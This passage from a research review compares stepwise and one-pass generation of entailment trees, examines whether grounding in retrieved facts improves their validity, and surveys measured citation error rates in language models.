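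Medical reasoning is much less tidy. Kohli, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering*, had a small model recommend the next step in 40 real cases from paediatric urology and explain its reasoning. Two physicians labelled the 305 statements in these explanations. Other models then judged the same statements, as well as steps from the olympiad-level proofs in *Hard2Verify*:

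| Judge | Bad steps caught, mathematics | Bad statements caught, medicine | Good statements accepted, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 85.7% | 43.4% | 81.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.6% | 40.7% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 70.0% | 28.3% | 93.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | 30.6% | 4.1% | 95.6% |

On the medical cases, every judge missed more than half of the bad statements. Kohli and colleagues made the test harder by counting hedged and partly true statements as bad, and several of the judges are small or cheap models. The physicians also judged whether a statement was clinically right, and a statement can be clinically wrong even if it follows from what came before.

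Kohli and colleagues then asked the models only whether a few earlier statements supported a later one. A program checked whether each statement had a complete chain of support going back to the case description. With this method, Qwen3-30B caught 51.0% of the bad medical statements instead of 4.1%, but the share of good statements it accepted fell from 95.6% to 59.4%.

The best result with this method was 0.577 on a scale that balances the two kinds of error, barely above the 0.568 that GPT-5.4-mini achieved by judging directly. Random guessing would score about 0.5. On the mathematics, Kohli and colleagues tested four models with and without the method, and it helped the two weaker judges but slightly hurt the two stronger ones.

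## Are trees built step by step more valid than trees written in one pass?

In most experiments, models that build trees step by step write more valid steps than models that write the whole tree at once. Stepwise systems often also have a verifier, extra training data or a better way of finding facts, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from working in steps. The experiments date from 2021 to 2024. Most used T5, and a few used ChatGPT or GPT-4.

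### Comparisons within one implementation

Yang and colleagues made the cleanest comparison, building three versions of their system with the same code and the same size of T5. The first writes the whole tree in one pass, the second writes one step per call, and the third is the full NLProofS, which adds the verifier and search. They trained each version five times and tested it on Task 2, where the input includes distractors.

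| | One pass | Stepwise | Stepwise with verifier and search |
|---|---|---|---|
| All leaves right | 45.6% | 56.5% | 58.8% |
| Whole tree matches | 27.1% | 31.8% | 33.3% |
| Standard deviation of the whole-tree score | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Seconds per question | 1.9 | 2.2 | 4.4 |

Building trees step by step raised the score by 4.7 points, about three times the standard deviation between training runs. With five runs of each version, the standard error of the difference is about 0.9 points, so luck in training is unlikely to explain the gain. The verifier and search added another 1.5 points, which could be luck. But the standard deviations don't reflect the choice of test questions. The test had only 340 questions, and 4.7 points is 16 questions, so a different set could give a noticeably larger or smaller gap.

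The gain seems to come almost entirely from choosing better facts. Among trees with the right leaves, about 59% of the one-pass trees and 56% of the stepwise trees matched the gold tree in full. The stepwise model got the leaves right more often, but was no better at arranging them and writing the conclusions. (The extra trees it got right may have been harder to arrange, which would hide a small improvement.)

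Hong and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared EntailmentWriter with its stepwise version, EntailmentWriter-Iter, using the same size of T5. On Task 1, where every supplied fact belongs in the tree, the one-pass model failed to use exactly those facts in about one tree in six, compared with about one in forty for the stepwise model. Yet the number of matching trees rose only from 117 to 119 out of 340. It rose from 79 to 85 on Task 2, and from 4 to 5 on Task 3, where the facts come from the full corpus.

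The results for IRGR are less favourable to stepwise generation. Ribeiro and colleagues report that 32.1% of IRGR's trees matched on Task 1, compared with 33.5% of EntailmentWriter's. On Task 2, the figures were 21.8% and 20.9%. IRGR was much worse at choosing facts when there were distractors: 23.8% of its trees had the right leaves, compared with 35.6% of EntailmentWriter's. This is probably because IRGR's generator was trained on inputs containing only gold facts, so it never had to ignore a distractor.

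When the right facts are supplied, these three pairs of systems give little reason to prefer either method. The difference was two trees in Hong and colleagues' experiment and about five in Ribeiro and colleagues', and the two experiments favored different methods.

Yang and colleagues also tested their three versions on logic puzzles from a dataset called RuleTaker. The one-pass version gave the right proof 72.7% of the time, the stepwise version 84.2% and the full system 99.2%. With about 26,000 test puzzles, chance can't explain gaps of this size, but working in steps may not explain all of the gap between the one-pass and stepwise versions. That gap was widest on one-step proofs (49.2% against 81.2%), which take one step whichever way the model writes them. Part of the difference may come from how the system compares proofs of a statement and its negation, which Yang and colleagues blame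 for the poor results of the two versions without a verifier.

### The published baseline

Papers on stepwise systems usually compare them with EntailmentWriter's published scores, which makes the advantage look larger than it is. EntailmentWriter's published score on Task 2 is 20.9% with T5-large, the model size most of these systems use. Hong and colleagues trained the same kind of model themselves and got 23.2%, and Yang and colleagues got 27.1%. These scores for one method differ by up to 6.2 points, more than the 4.7 points Yang and colleagues gained by building trees in steps.

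If they had compared their stepwise model only with the published figure, they would have reported a gain of 10.9 points, more than half of it due to a better implementation. They could not find the exact cause because EntailmentWriter's training code was not public. Their input left out the original question and answer, which EntailmentWriter receives, but they ruled this out as the cause because adding them back raised the score only from 27.1% to 27.5%.

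The stronger one-pass result also changes how the other stepwise systems look. These are the published scores for whole trees that match:

| System | Method | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentWriter (T5-large) | one pass | 33.5% | 20.9% | 2.4% |
| One-pass version by Yang and colleagues | one pass | | 27.1% | |
| IRGR | stepwise | 32.1% | 21.8% | 11.5% |
| RLET | stepwise | 34.8% | 25.7% | 6.9% |
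| MetGen | stepwise | 37.0% | 28.0% | 8.6% |
| NLProofS | stepwise | 38.9% | 33.3% | 6.9% |
| SEER | stepwise | 40.6% | 34.7% | 12.9% |

All five stepwise systems beat the published EntailmentWriter on Task 2. But IRGR and RLET score below the one-pass version by Yang and colleagues, and MetGen scores less than a point above it. Only NLProofS and SEER clearly beat it. Their scores differ by 1.4 points, about as much as NLProofS varies between training runs.

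### Finding facts in the full corpus

The largest improvements are on Task 3. Ribeiro and colleagues report a gain of around 300%, from 2.9% for the largest EntailmentWriter to 11.5% for IRGR. To find out where the gain came from, they removed parts of IRGR's retrieval but kept the generator.

| Version | Whole tree matches | Trees out of 340 |
|---|---|---|
| EntailmentWriter (11 billion parameters) | 2.9% | 10 |
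| IRGR, one search with the hypothesis | 3.2% | 11 |
| IRGR, facts already found also guide the first search | 8.2% | 28 |
| IRGR, with a new search before every step as well | 11.5% | 39 |

With an ordinary search, IRGR got only one more tree right than EntailmentWriter, which was a much larger model. Using each retrieved fact to help find the next one let IRGR get another 17 trees right. A one-pass model could also benefit from this search method, since IRGR finishes searching before it generates the first step of the tree.

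Searching again before every step added the last 11 trees. This gain does depend on working in steps, because each new search uses the previous step's conclusion. But repeated searching also lets the system retrieve more than 25 facts in total, so some of the gain may come from having more facts to choose from. When Ribeiro and colleagues tested the retriever separately, it found every gold leaf for 51.5% of questions with repeated searches and 44.7% without. The result with repeated searches is an upper limit, because those searches used the gold tree's conclusions, and in practice some of the conclusions will be wrong.

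Even the full IRGR produced no matching trees with three or more steps on this task. Most of its successes were on questions that required the fewest steps.

Systems can improve on Task 3 without better retrieval. MetGen used the same 25 retrieved sentences that Hong and colleagues gave to their versions of EntailmentWriter, but it matched 29 gold trees, compared with 4 for the one-pass version and 5 for the stepwise version, EntailmentWriter-Iter. Those sentences lacked at least one gold leaf for 68% of the questions, so no system using them could have matched more than about a third of the trees. MetGen and EntailmentWriter-Iter both work in steps, so MetGen's advantage must come from something else.

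### People's judgements of single steps

Matching the gold tree is a poor measure of validity, so three of the research groups also had people judge samples of steps. All three found that stepwise systems wrote more valid steps than single-pass systems.

| Study | One pass | Stepwise | Stepwise with further additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 43% | 65% | 77% (verifier and search) |
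| Bostrom and colleagues | 65.0% | 74.0% | 82.3% (extra training data) |
| Hong and colleagues | 38% | | 70% (MetGen) |

The one-pass systems in all three studies follow EntailmentWriter's design, but their scores range from 38% to 65%. The second study used a larger model, and its annotators may have been more lenient, since they accepted steps that needed a little extra world knowledge. Systems can therefore be compared only within each row.

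Yang and colleagues judged 100 steps from each system. That gives a margin of error of eight to ten points, so the 43% could be anywhere from 33% to 53%. The 22-point gap between EntailmentWriter and the stepwise model is too large to be chance. The 12-point gain from the verifier and search is borderline, with a 95% interval from about zero to 24 points. These calculations treat the steps as independent, so the uncertainty is greater if several came from the same tree.

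The 43% baseline in that first row comes from EntailmentWriter, not from the stronger one-pass version that Yang and colleagues built themselves. If their version also wrote better steps than EntailmentWriter, the benefit of building trees step by step would be smaller than 22 points.

Bostrom and colleagues took more precautions, mixing 300 steps from three systems and having three annotators label each step without knowing which system wrote it. The annotators agreed fairly well (Cohen's kappa 0.72). The full SCSearch system beat the one-pass model by 17 points, but nearly half of that gap came from training on extra single-inference examples that the one-pass model didn't have. Without those examples the gap was 9 points, which is too small to rule out chance with a sample of this size.

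In Hong and colleagues' sample, almost half of MetGen's 32-point gain came from having fewer steps that relied on an uncited fact. A stepwise system whose input includes every fact, like EntailmentWriter-Iter, wouldn't necessarily have this benefit.

Stepwise models may also make different mistakes. Ribeiro and colleagues examined 50 trees from the stepwise model IRGR that differed from the gold trees, and found that 17% of the step errors were conclusions that copied a premise. In Dalvi and colleagues' analysis of the single-pass model EntailmentWriter, such repetition made up 41% of the faulty steps. These percentages are shares of errors, not of all steps, and different people classified the errors, so they don't establish that IRGR repeats premises less often. The most common error for both models was a conclusion that did not follow from its premises.

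One of IRGR's errors also shows how strict the annotators could be. IRGR inferred that the kilogram can be used to measure the mass of an automobile from the premises that the kilogram is used to measure heavy objects and that an automobile is usually a heavy object. Ribeiro and colleagues called this inference invalid because neither premise mentions mass, though many readers would accept it.

### Valid steps and finished explanations

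A system can raise its share of valid steps by giving up on questions it can't explain. SCSearch derived the correct hypothesis for only 48.8% of the Task 1 questions and 52.9% of the Task 2 questions. Bostrom and colleagues compared it with a version of the one-pass model that first labels the hypothesis as provable (T) or not (F), then writes a tree. That model wrote T for every correct hypothesis.

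This does not mean that the one-pass model proved them all. It commits to T before it writes the tree, so it can follow T with steps that make no sense. It was worse than SCSearch at showing why a hypothesis was supported, but better at deciding whether it was. On Task 2, its T or F scored 0.95 at distinguishing correct hypotheses from ones that did not fit the facts, compared with 0.85 for SCSearch (0.5 is chance). Its confidence in the tree itself scored only 0.62.

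Which system is more useful depends on whether having no explanation is better than having one that may contain invalid steps. SCSearch would leave about half of the questions unexplained. The one-pass model would explain every question, but about a third of its steps would be invalid, and its output wouldn't indicate which ones.

### From valid steps to valid trees

A reader who wants to rely on a tree needs all of its steps to be valid. If each step is valid with probability p, independently of the others, a tree with n steps is valid with probability pⁿ. For the three systems that Yang and colleagues judged, this gives:

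| | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentWriter | 43% | 18% | 8% | 1% |
| Stepwise model | 65% | 42% | 27% | 12% |
| Full NLProofS | 77% | 59% | 46% | 27% |

The average gold tree has about three steps. In a tree of that length, raising the share of valid steps from 43% to 77% would make the whole tree almost six times as likely to be valid, but more than half of NLProofS's trees would still contain an invalid step.

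The independence assumption is doubtful, though. Some questions are harder than others, so invalid steps probably cluster in the same trees. An early mistake can also cause later ones, for instance when a bad conclusion leaves the model without a premise it needs. With clustering, more trees have no invalid steps than independence would predict. If 77% of steps are valid, the share of three-step trees with no invalid step could be anywhere from 31%, if no tree has more than one invalid step, to 77%, if every tree is either entirely valid or entirely invalid.

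Hong and colleagues' study allows a rough check of the assumption, because the students judged whole trees as well as steps. On Task 2, they judged 38% of EntailmentWriter's steps valid. If its trees were as long as the gold trees and errors were independent, about 14% of the trees should have been valid, but the students accepted 26%. They judged 70% of MetGen's steps valid, for which the same calculation gives about 40% of trees, and they accepted 39%. The samples are small, but EntailmentWriter's errors seem to cluster. Its valid steps are probably concentrated in short trees.

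These are the shares of whole trees that the students accepted, out of 100 questions:

| | Without distractors | With distractors |
|---|---|---|
| EntailmentWriter (one pass) | 46% | 26% |
| EntailmentWriter-Iter (stepwise) | 47% | 35% |
| MetGen (stepwise) | 53% | 39% |

This agrees with the automatic scores from the same kind of comparison. Working in steps made almost no difference when the model was given exactly the right facts, but made a larger difference when it had to choose them. With a sample of 100 questions, the nine-point gain with distractors could still be due to chance, although testing all the systems on the same questions makes the comparison somewhat more precise than separate samples would.

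The whole-tree results are also much weaker than the single-step results. MetGen nearly doubled the share of valid steps, but on Task 2 most of its trees still failed.

### What MetGen's parts contribute

MetGen differs from EntailmentWriter in several ways, and Hong and colleagues removed some of them in turn. Combined with the scores of their two EntailmentWriter models, this gives a rough breakdown of the improvement on Task 2:

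| Version | Whole tree matches | Trees out of 340 |
|---|---|---|
| EntailmentWriter | 23.2% | 79 |
| EntailmentWriter-Iter | 25.0% | 85 |
| MetGen without types of inference or Wikipedia data | 25.9% | 88 |
| MetGen with types of inference only | 27.4% | 93 |
| MetGen with both | 27.7% | 94 |

Six of the 15 extra trees came from working in steps. Dividing the work between a controller and a model that writes conclusions added three, and telling that model which type of inference to perform added five. Additional training data from Wikipedia added one. Each tree is worth only 0.3 points, so the exact numbers matter little, but no single change accounts for the whole improvement.

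The Wikipedia data made less difference here than the extra data did for SCSearch. This may be partly because Bostrom and colleagues had people judge the steps, and better-written steps don't always produce more matches with the gold tree. It may also be because MetGen had over a thousand EntailmentBank trees to learn from. When trained on only about 13 of those trees (1%), MetGen matched 14.7% of the gold trees, compared with 10.0% for the best of the other systems. Hong and colleagues attribute this advantage, which is larger than with the full set, to the Wikipedia data.

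Hong and colleagues removed the controller from a version of MetGen that has a separate model for each module and is about five times larger than the one in the table. The share of matching trees fell from 28.0% to 3.2% on Task 2, and from 37.0% to 28.8% on Task 1, which has no distractors. A system that builds trees in small steps but chooses those steps badly can therefore do far worse than one that writes the whole tree in one pass.

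### ChatGPT with the same chance to discard bad trees

None of these experiments pairs a one-pass T5 model with a verifier. Yang and colleagues added one only to the stepwise version, so their results can't show how valid the trees would be if a one-pass model wrote several and a verifier picked the best.

Weir and colleagues came closer to testing this with ChatGPT. Their one-pass system retrieves one set of facts and writes a whole tree. Their stepwise system retrieves facts again before each step, for up to ten steps. Each system writes five trees for every answer option. A judge scores the trees, and the option with the highest-scoring tree becomes the answer. Both systems can discard bad trees, but only after finishing them.

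They compared these two systems with TREEWISE, their own search system. GPT-4 gave each final tree an integrity score based on its weakest step. In half of the tests, each system's judge or filter was a model trained on GPT-4's ratings of steps.

| Questions and source of facts | Trained on GPT-4's ratings? | Integrity: one pass | Integrity: stepwise | Integrity: TREEWISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science, WorldTree | yes | 66.4 | 69.5 | 75.2 |
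| Science, WorldTree | no | 66.1 | 68.1 | 71.6 |
| Science, Wikipedia | yes | 66.4 | 68.3 | 74.7 |
| Science, Wikipedia | no | 64.0 | 64.7 | 71.9 |
| HotpotQA, Wikipedia | yes | 59.1 | 58.8 | 66.6 |
| HotpotQA, Wikipedia | no | 57.7 | 58.6 | 62.9 |

The stepwise system built better trees than the one-pass system in five of the six tests, but never by much more than three points. In the sixth, its trees were slightly worse. TREEWISE beat the stepwise system by 3.5 to 7.8 points, so searching and filtering during construction made a bigger difference than working in steps did.

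The stepwise system's answers were usually worse, however:

| Questions and source of facts | Trained on GPT-4's ratings? | Correct answers: one pass | Correct answers: stepwise | Correct answers: TREEWISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science, WorldTree | yes | 68.7% | 66.4% | 79.2% |
| Science, WorldTree | no | 68.7% | 63.7% | 72.8% |
| Science, Wikipedia | yes | 57.6% | 56.8% | 73.2% |
| Science, Wikipedia | no | 55.1% | 51.5% | 69.0% |
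| HotpotQA, Wikipedia | yes | 48.5% | 47.5% | 51.3% |
| HotpotQA, Wikipedia | no | 43.0% | 49.4% | 46.1% |

One possible reason is that writing in steps improves the trees for wrong answers as well as right ones. Each system picks its answer by comparing trees, so a more convincing tree for a wrong option can lead it to choose that option. But many of the differences are small. A one-point gap on the 340 science questions is three or four questions. The stepwise system gave better answers than the one-pass system in only one test, where the gap was larger, at 6.4 points on 419 HotpotQA questions. It also beat TREEWISE in that test.

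TREEWISE had far more computation available than the simpler systems. Its search can consider thousands of sets of premises, while they write five trees per option. A one-pass system that wrote hundreds of trees might close part of the gap, if the judge could reliably pick the best. Training on GPT-4's ratings and then scoring with GPT-4 is circular, but that can't explain TREEWISE's whole lead, because TREEWISE also had the best integrity scores in the "no" rows.

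### GPT-4 with three prompting methods

In SEER's evaluation, Chen and colleagues compared three ways of prompting a November 2023 version of GPT-4 on Task 3. The model scored 10.8% with chain of thought, 11.0% with Tree of Thoughts, which explores several partial solutions, and 10.5% with ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and actions such as retrieving information. On 340 questions, these scores differ by at most two trees, so replacing ordinary chain of thought with a more elaborate procedure had no visible effect.

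SEER scored 12.9% with a much smaller model, which is about six or seven more trees than GPT-4. But SEER had trained on the annotators' trees, whereas GPT-4 could learn what they look like only from its prompt. All of GPT-4's intermediate conclusions matched the annotators' in 20.0% to 21.5% of its trees, compared with 18.8% for SEER.

Another of their experiments shows that these matches can be misleading evidence of good reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they scored both the answers and how often the steps matched a reference solution. SEER matched more of the reference solutions than GPT-4 (13.4% against 10.0%) but answered far fewer problems correctly (21.4% against 94.0%). GPT-4 must have solved most of the problems differently from the reference, or written its steps down differently. Many of its entailment trees may also differ from the reference trees in these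 ways, but nobody checked by hand whether they were valid.

### Current models

These models are all well out of date. Newer ones make fewer errors in a single pass, which leaves less for stepwise generation to fix, but they can also follow more complicated instructions for building and checking a tree. The old results therefore don't show whether the gap has narrowed or widened. A non-exhaustive search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment comparing the validity of entailment trees that a current model wrote step by step and in one pass.

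Recent work tends to generate the whole structure first and check it afterwards. *ARCHE* (2025), for example, has language models turn the introductions of scientific papers into reasoning trees. A program checks each tree for problems such as disconnected statements, and the model revises the trees that fail. This shows which models need the most correction, but *ARCHE* has no stepwise version for comparison.

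The closest evidence on current models comes from *Prove What You Can* (Canoğlu and Qara, 2026), which tested five models, including GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3, on logic problems. Each model wrote a complete proof tree in one output and judged whether a statement was true, false or uncertain. A second stage translated each step into formal logic and used a theorem prover (a program that searches for formal proofs) to test whether the step's conclusion followed from the premises it cited.

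Putting the reasoning into a tree did not by itself make the models more accurate on ProverQA, whose hardest problems take six to nine steps. With a tree, their own verdicts were right 65.0% of the time on average, the same as with an ordinary chain of thought and close to the 65.4% with no written reasoning. With the theorem prover, accuracy rose to 78.8%.

That gain is a poor measure of how many steps were valid, because the system never changes a true or false answer. It acts only when the model answers "uncertain", which happened on 47.4% of the ProverQA problems. The prover then tries to finish the proof, using the original premises and whichever of the model's steps passed the test. Across four sets of problems, this corrected 326 answers and made 19 correct answers wrong. So the models had often made useful progress but stopped before reaching a conclusion. Canoğlu and Qara did not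 test whether the models would have got further by writing one step at a time.

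## Does grounding in supporting facts make an explanation more valid?

Grounding shows where the premises of an explanation came from, but it doesn't ensure that the conclusion follows from them. A tree can have a source for every leaf and still contain an invalid step. Grounding can affect validity indirectly, though, because the facts available to a model limit which steps it can write.

Two bad versions of the notebook-paper argument show the difference:

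| Premises | Conclusion | All premises sourced? | Valid step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| paper is recyclable; notebook paper is a kind of paper | notebook paper is made from recycled paper | yes | no |
| paper can be recycled 40 times; notebook paper is a kind of paper | notebook paper can be recycled 40 times | no | yes |

In the first row, both premises come from the corpus, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because something can be recyclable without being made from recycled material. In the second row, the conclusion follows from the premises, but the figure of 40 is invented. Checking the sources would catch only the second error, and a verifier that scores entailment would catch only the first.

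### Trees with generated leaves

Dalvi and colleagues trained a version of EntailmentWriter that receives only a question and its answer and writes the supporting facts, the leaves of the tree, itself. They ran it on Challenge300, a set of 300 questions on various subjects, and judged a random sample of the trees by hand. About 35% were valid and not vacuous. About a quarter of the rest were valid but mostly repeated the question and answer.

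Grounding could help by making these vacuous trees less common. A model that writes its own premises can assume what it is supposed to prove. For example, it could explain why someone should ice an injured ankle by starting from "people should ice injured ankles". A corpus of general facts is less likely to contain the answer in that form, so a grounded model usually has to derive it. But a model that writes its own premises can also produce valid steps more easily, because it can add whatever premise a step needs.

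The added premise may be false, though. One of the trees that Dalvi and colleagues present as a good example explains why cheese won't melt in a fridge. Its last step relies on the generated premise "Cold objects do not melt in cold temperatures", which is false because an ice cube melts in a fridge. Validity doesn't require true premises, so the 35% doesn't show how many trees had true leaves. Dalvi and colleagues acknowledge that the model sometimes writes false or nonsensical statements, and suggest adding a program to check them.

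The 35% isn't directly comparable to EntailmentWriter's similar Task 1 score, because that score counts matches with gold trees, which the Challenge300 questions don't have. Dalvi and colleagues accepted 58% of Task 1 trees when they checked them by hand. That is a closer comparison, but the questions still differ, and the Task 1 model received exactly the facts it needed.

Dalvi and colleagues also tested EntailmentWriter on eQASC, another set of questions it had not trained on, this time with ten retrieved sentences for each question. There, 26% of its trees matched one of the listed explanations. This is lower than 35%, but eQASC doesn't list every valid explanation, so the difference isn't evidence that supplying facts made the reasoning worse. A fair test would give one model the same questions with and without facts and have the same people judge every step, which Dalvi and colleagues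 did not do.

### When a needed fact is missing

EntailmentWriter's retriever found 66.1% of the needed facts on average, but a tree needs all of its leaves. Ribeiro and colleagues found that the same retriever returned every gold leaf for only 34.7% of questions. Even with IRGR's repeated searches, about half of the questions lacked at least one gold leaf.

As in the astronaut tree, the hardest leaves to find tend to be deep in the tree and share few words with the hypothesis. In Ribeiro and colleagues' analysis, the leaves their retriever found shared 28.5% more words and 68.6% more two-word phrases with the hypothesis than the ones it missed. The missing fact may be as obvious as "a human is a kind of animal", and a reader can easily supply it without noticing that it isn't in the tree.

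If the search fails to find "paper is recyclable", a model may still write "notebook paper is recyclable" from what it learned in training and cite the two facts it has. The resulting tree would have a source for every leaf and a true conclusion, but its first step would be invalid.

Missing facts can also leave part of the hypothesis unsupported. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a tree meant to show that light years can measure the distance between stars in the Milky Way. IRGR left out the facts that the Milky Way is a galaxy and that galaxies are made of stars, so the tree did not support the part about stars in the Milky Way.

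In their sample of 50 faulty trees, 52% of the errors were wrong or missing leaves, and 32% were invalid or skipped steps. They note that these problems often occur together, since a model that skips a step also uses fewer facts. However, this sample comes from the task with distractors, where the input contained every needed fact, so better retrieval would not have fixed these trees. Neither paper measures how many invalid steps in the full-corpus task result from failed retrieval.

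A model that lacks a direct fact may also argue from something less relevant. In one step from RDTE, Weir and colleagues' dataset, the conclusion is that Ordos City is in western China. The premises are that Ordos is mostly rural and that such areas of China are often in the west. Annotators rated this step 2 out of 5 because a rural city could still be in the east. A source stating where Ordos is would have made the argument unnecessary.

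TREEWISE avoids some of these mistakes by abandoning a branch when it can't find support for a premise, so when a fact is missing, it is more likely to produce no explanation than a bad one.

### From a clean fact base to Wikipedia

Weir and colleagues tested their systems on the same science questions with both WorldTree and Wikipedia, which allows a comparison of the two sources. With Wikipedia, TREEWISE's accuracy fell from 79.2% to 73.2%, but its tree integrity score barely changed, from 75.2 to 74.7. The simpler systems showed a similar pattern:

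| System | Trained on GPT-4's ratings? | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in tree integrity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREEWISE | yes | −6.0 | −0.5 |
| TREEWISE | no | −3.8 | +0.3 |
| Stepwise | yes | −9.6 | −1.2 |
| Stepwise | no | −12.2 | −3.4 |
| One pass | yes | −11.1 | 0.0 |
| One pass | no | −13.6 | −2.1 |

Wikipedia covers far more than WorldTree, but it is less likely to include simple facts such as "notebook paper is a kind of paper". A system may therefore fail to complete a good tree for the right answer and choose another option. Its integrity score can still stay high, because each system selects the tree that its own judge or filter rates best, and a convincing tree for the wrong answer would also score well.

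The integrity score also measures more than validity, since it covers the link between each leaf and its source as well as the truth and relevance of the premises. This link matters more with Wikipedia, where a leaf is usually a sentence that the model wrote and a passage has to entail, than with WorldTree, where the leaf can be the stored fact itself.

Both of these conditions are grounded, so the comparison can't show whether grounding improves validity. It suggests that with a messier source, these systems mainly answer fewer questions correctly, and that the quality of the trees they choose depends more on how they build and select trees than on the source. TREEWISE's trees scored higher with Wikipedia than the one-pass system's trees did with WorldTree.

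### Can a grounded tree support a wrong answer?

If every leaf in a tree is true and every step strictly preserves truth, the answer must be true, so a tree for a wrong answer must have a false leaf or a faulty step. The RDTE annotations fit this, since steps for wrong answers passed only on HotpotQA, where annotators did not judge whether the premises were true.

One HotpotQA question asks which acclaimed director made several mob movies featuring the actor Frank Vincent. The model supported the wrong answer, Ralph De Vito, with three premises: Vincent appeared in *Remedy*, he appeared in *The Sopranos* and several mob movies, and De Vito directed several mob movies. Annotators rejected this step because the premises don't connect De Vito's movies to Vincent's. If the model had added a premise that they were the same movies, the conclusion would have followed, and annotators could have found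 the error only by checking the facts.

In principle, true leaves and valid steps together rule out wrong answers, but a grounded system checks whether a source supports a leaf, which is not quite the same as checking whether the leaf is true. For example, it might find one source for "birds can fly" and another for "a penguin is a kind of bird." Many readers would accept each sentence separately, but together they suggest that penguins can fly. The RDTE rubric allows a premise to have exceptions only if they don't matter to the question, so "birds can fly" could get full marks in a tree about sparrows but not in one about penguins. A program that only looks for a matching source would accept it in both.

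Verifiers also make mistakes, and they have more chances to do so when an answer is wrong, because every tree supporting it contains a flaw they could miss. TREEWISE chose the wrong answer to about one in five science questions using WorldTree and more than one in four using Wikipedia. Some of these errors may come from failing to find a tree for the right answer, but they still show that requiring sources and filtering steps doesn't guarantee a correct result.

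### Likelihoods instead of entailment

Another approach is to let a leaf be uncertain. *BONSAI* (Sanders and Van Durme, 2025) uses GPT-4o to split a claim into smaller claims, usually two at a time, until they are too simple to split or the tree reaches a depth limit. It then retrieves a few pieces of evidence for each leaf. A language model gives the leaf an initial likelihood based on the general context, then adjusts it for each piece of evidence in turn.

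If a claim H splits into A and B, Bonsai's full method calculates its probability as

```
P(H) = P(A given B) × P(B)
```

where each probability also depends on the evidence. Suppose B is "notebook paper can be recycled", with a probability of 0.95, and A is that this can happen many times, with a probability of 0.6 if B is true. The whole claim then gets 0.57. A reader can see that the doubt is mostly about "many times", whereas a system that requires entailment would have to either accept or reject that leaf.

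The calculation assumes that A and B together are equivalent to H. If GPT-4o splits a claim badly, such as by leaving out a condition, the total can be wrong even if the leaf scores are reasonable. The evidence attached to a leaf also doesn't have to entail the leaf, only make it more or less likely. Sanders and Van Durme acknowledge that Bonsai gives up some ability to prove entailment systematically, and say that a system like TREEWISE may be preferable when such proof matters.

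Bonsai answered 87.7% of multiple-choice science questions correctly using a simpler method that multiplies the leaf scores. The paper compares this with TREEWISE's 79.2%, but TREEWISE used ChatGPT, a weaker model, and the two sets of questions were not identical. When GPT-4o picked the answer after reading all the leaves and their scores, accuracy rose to 95.6%. But GPT-4o scored 96.0% on ARC, the source of these questions, without any supplied facts, so it may have relied mostly on its own knowledge. The tree also doesn't show how GPT-4o got from the leaves to its choice. None of these figures measures how many trees were valid.

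### Do cited sources support the claims?

Much of the recent evidence on grounding comes from systems that write prose with citations. A cited sentence is like a small entailment tree with the source as its leaf, and it can fail in similar ways.

The source that a model cites may not exist. In a test described in *GhostCite* (2026), 50.29% of the 331,809 references that language models produced were invalid. Such references are equivalent to invented leaves in an entailment tree, and a program can find most of them by looking up each reference.

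An explanation can cite a real source that doesn't support its claim. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) asked ten models with web search 11,200 questions from specialist online forums and evaluated 761,495 of the resulting citations. In 30.6% of these citations, the model's sentence seriously distorted the source or had no basis in it. Separately, 27.1% of the citations used a type of source unsuited to the subject, such as a personal blog for a medical question.

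Citing unsuitable sources and misrepresenting sources were largely independent problems, and models that did well on one often did badly on the other. GPT-5 used unsuitable sources for only 8.0% of its citations but misrepresented its sources in 42.3%. For Claude Haiku, the figures were 30.1% and 12.3%. The exact rates matter less than the finding that choosing a good source and representing it accurately are different skills, because newer models have since replaced GPT-5 and Seo and colleagues could retrieve only 58.3% of the cited web pages.

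Other tests give different rates. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark in which the linked page supported the claim 78% of the time for OpenAI Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. In another, the best system scored only 65% for citation quality. Results also depend on how precise a citation has to be. The models tested in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) usually identified the right document but had trouble locating the exact passage. An entailment tree needs this precision because each leaf is a single sentence.

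*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan et al., 2026) examines where errors arise in three "deep research" systems, in which several models search the web, take notes and write a report. The study compared each model's sentences with the material it had received. Components that extracted or summarised text from one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of sentences. Components that did other work, mostly combining material from several sources, made mistakes in 16.8% to 92.5% of sentences.

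This suggests that combining sources is harder than reporting what one of them contains. Similarly, a model can choose the right leaves for an entailment tree and still draw the wrong conclusion. But the components also used different models, and many of the mistakes were missing or incomplete citations for sentences that the material supported. In one system, AI-Q, the model that assembled the final report introduced 84.7% of the system's errors, but only about 31% of that model's errors were unsupported claims. An entailment tree should be less likely to lose citations, because each conclusion stays linked to its premises.

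### Did the model use the source it cites?

A cited document may support a claim without being the model's source for it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also influenced what the model wrote. Suppose a model writes that Berlin is the capital of Germany because it learned this in training, then finds a document that supports the statement and cites it. The citation is correct but unfaithful, though it looks the same as a faithful one.

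The distinction applies to trees too. TREEWISE often proposes a premise first and then looks for a passage that supports it, so the passage may have had no influence on the premise. The tree is no less valid, since readers can still check the passage, but they can't assume the passage shows how the model arrived at the premise.

To test whether a model actually uses the documents it cites, Wallat and colleagues had Command R+, a model trained to cite sources, answer questions from retrieved documents. They then copied a short phrase from its answer, such as "Emperor penguin", into a different document and asked again. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else. They took this as a sign that the model was matching words to find a citation for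 an answer it already had.

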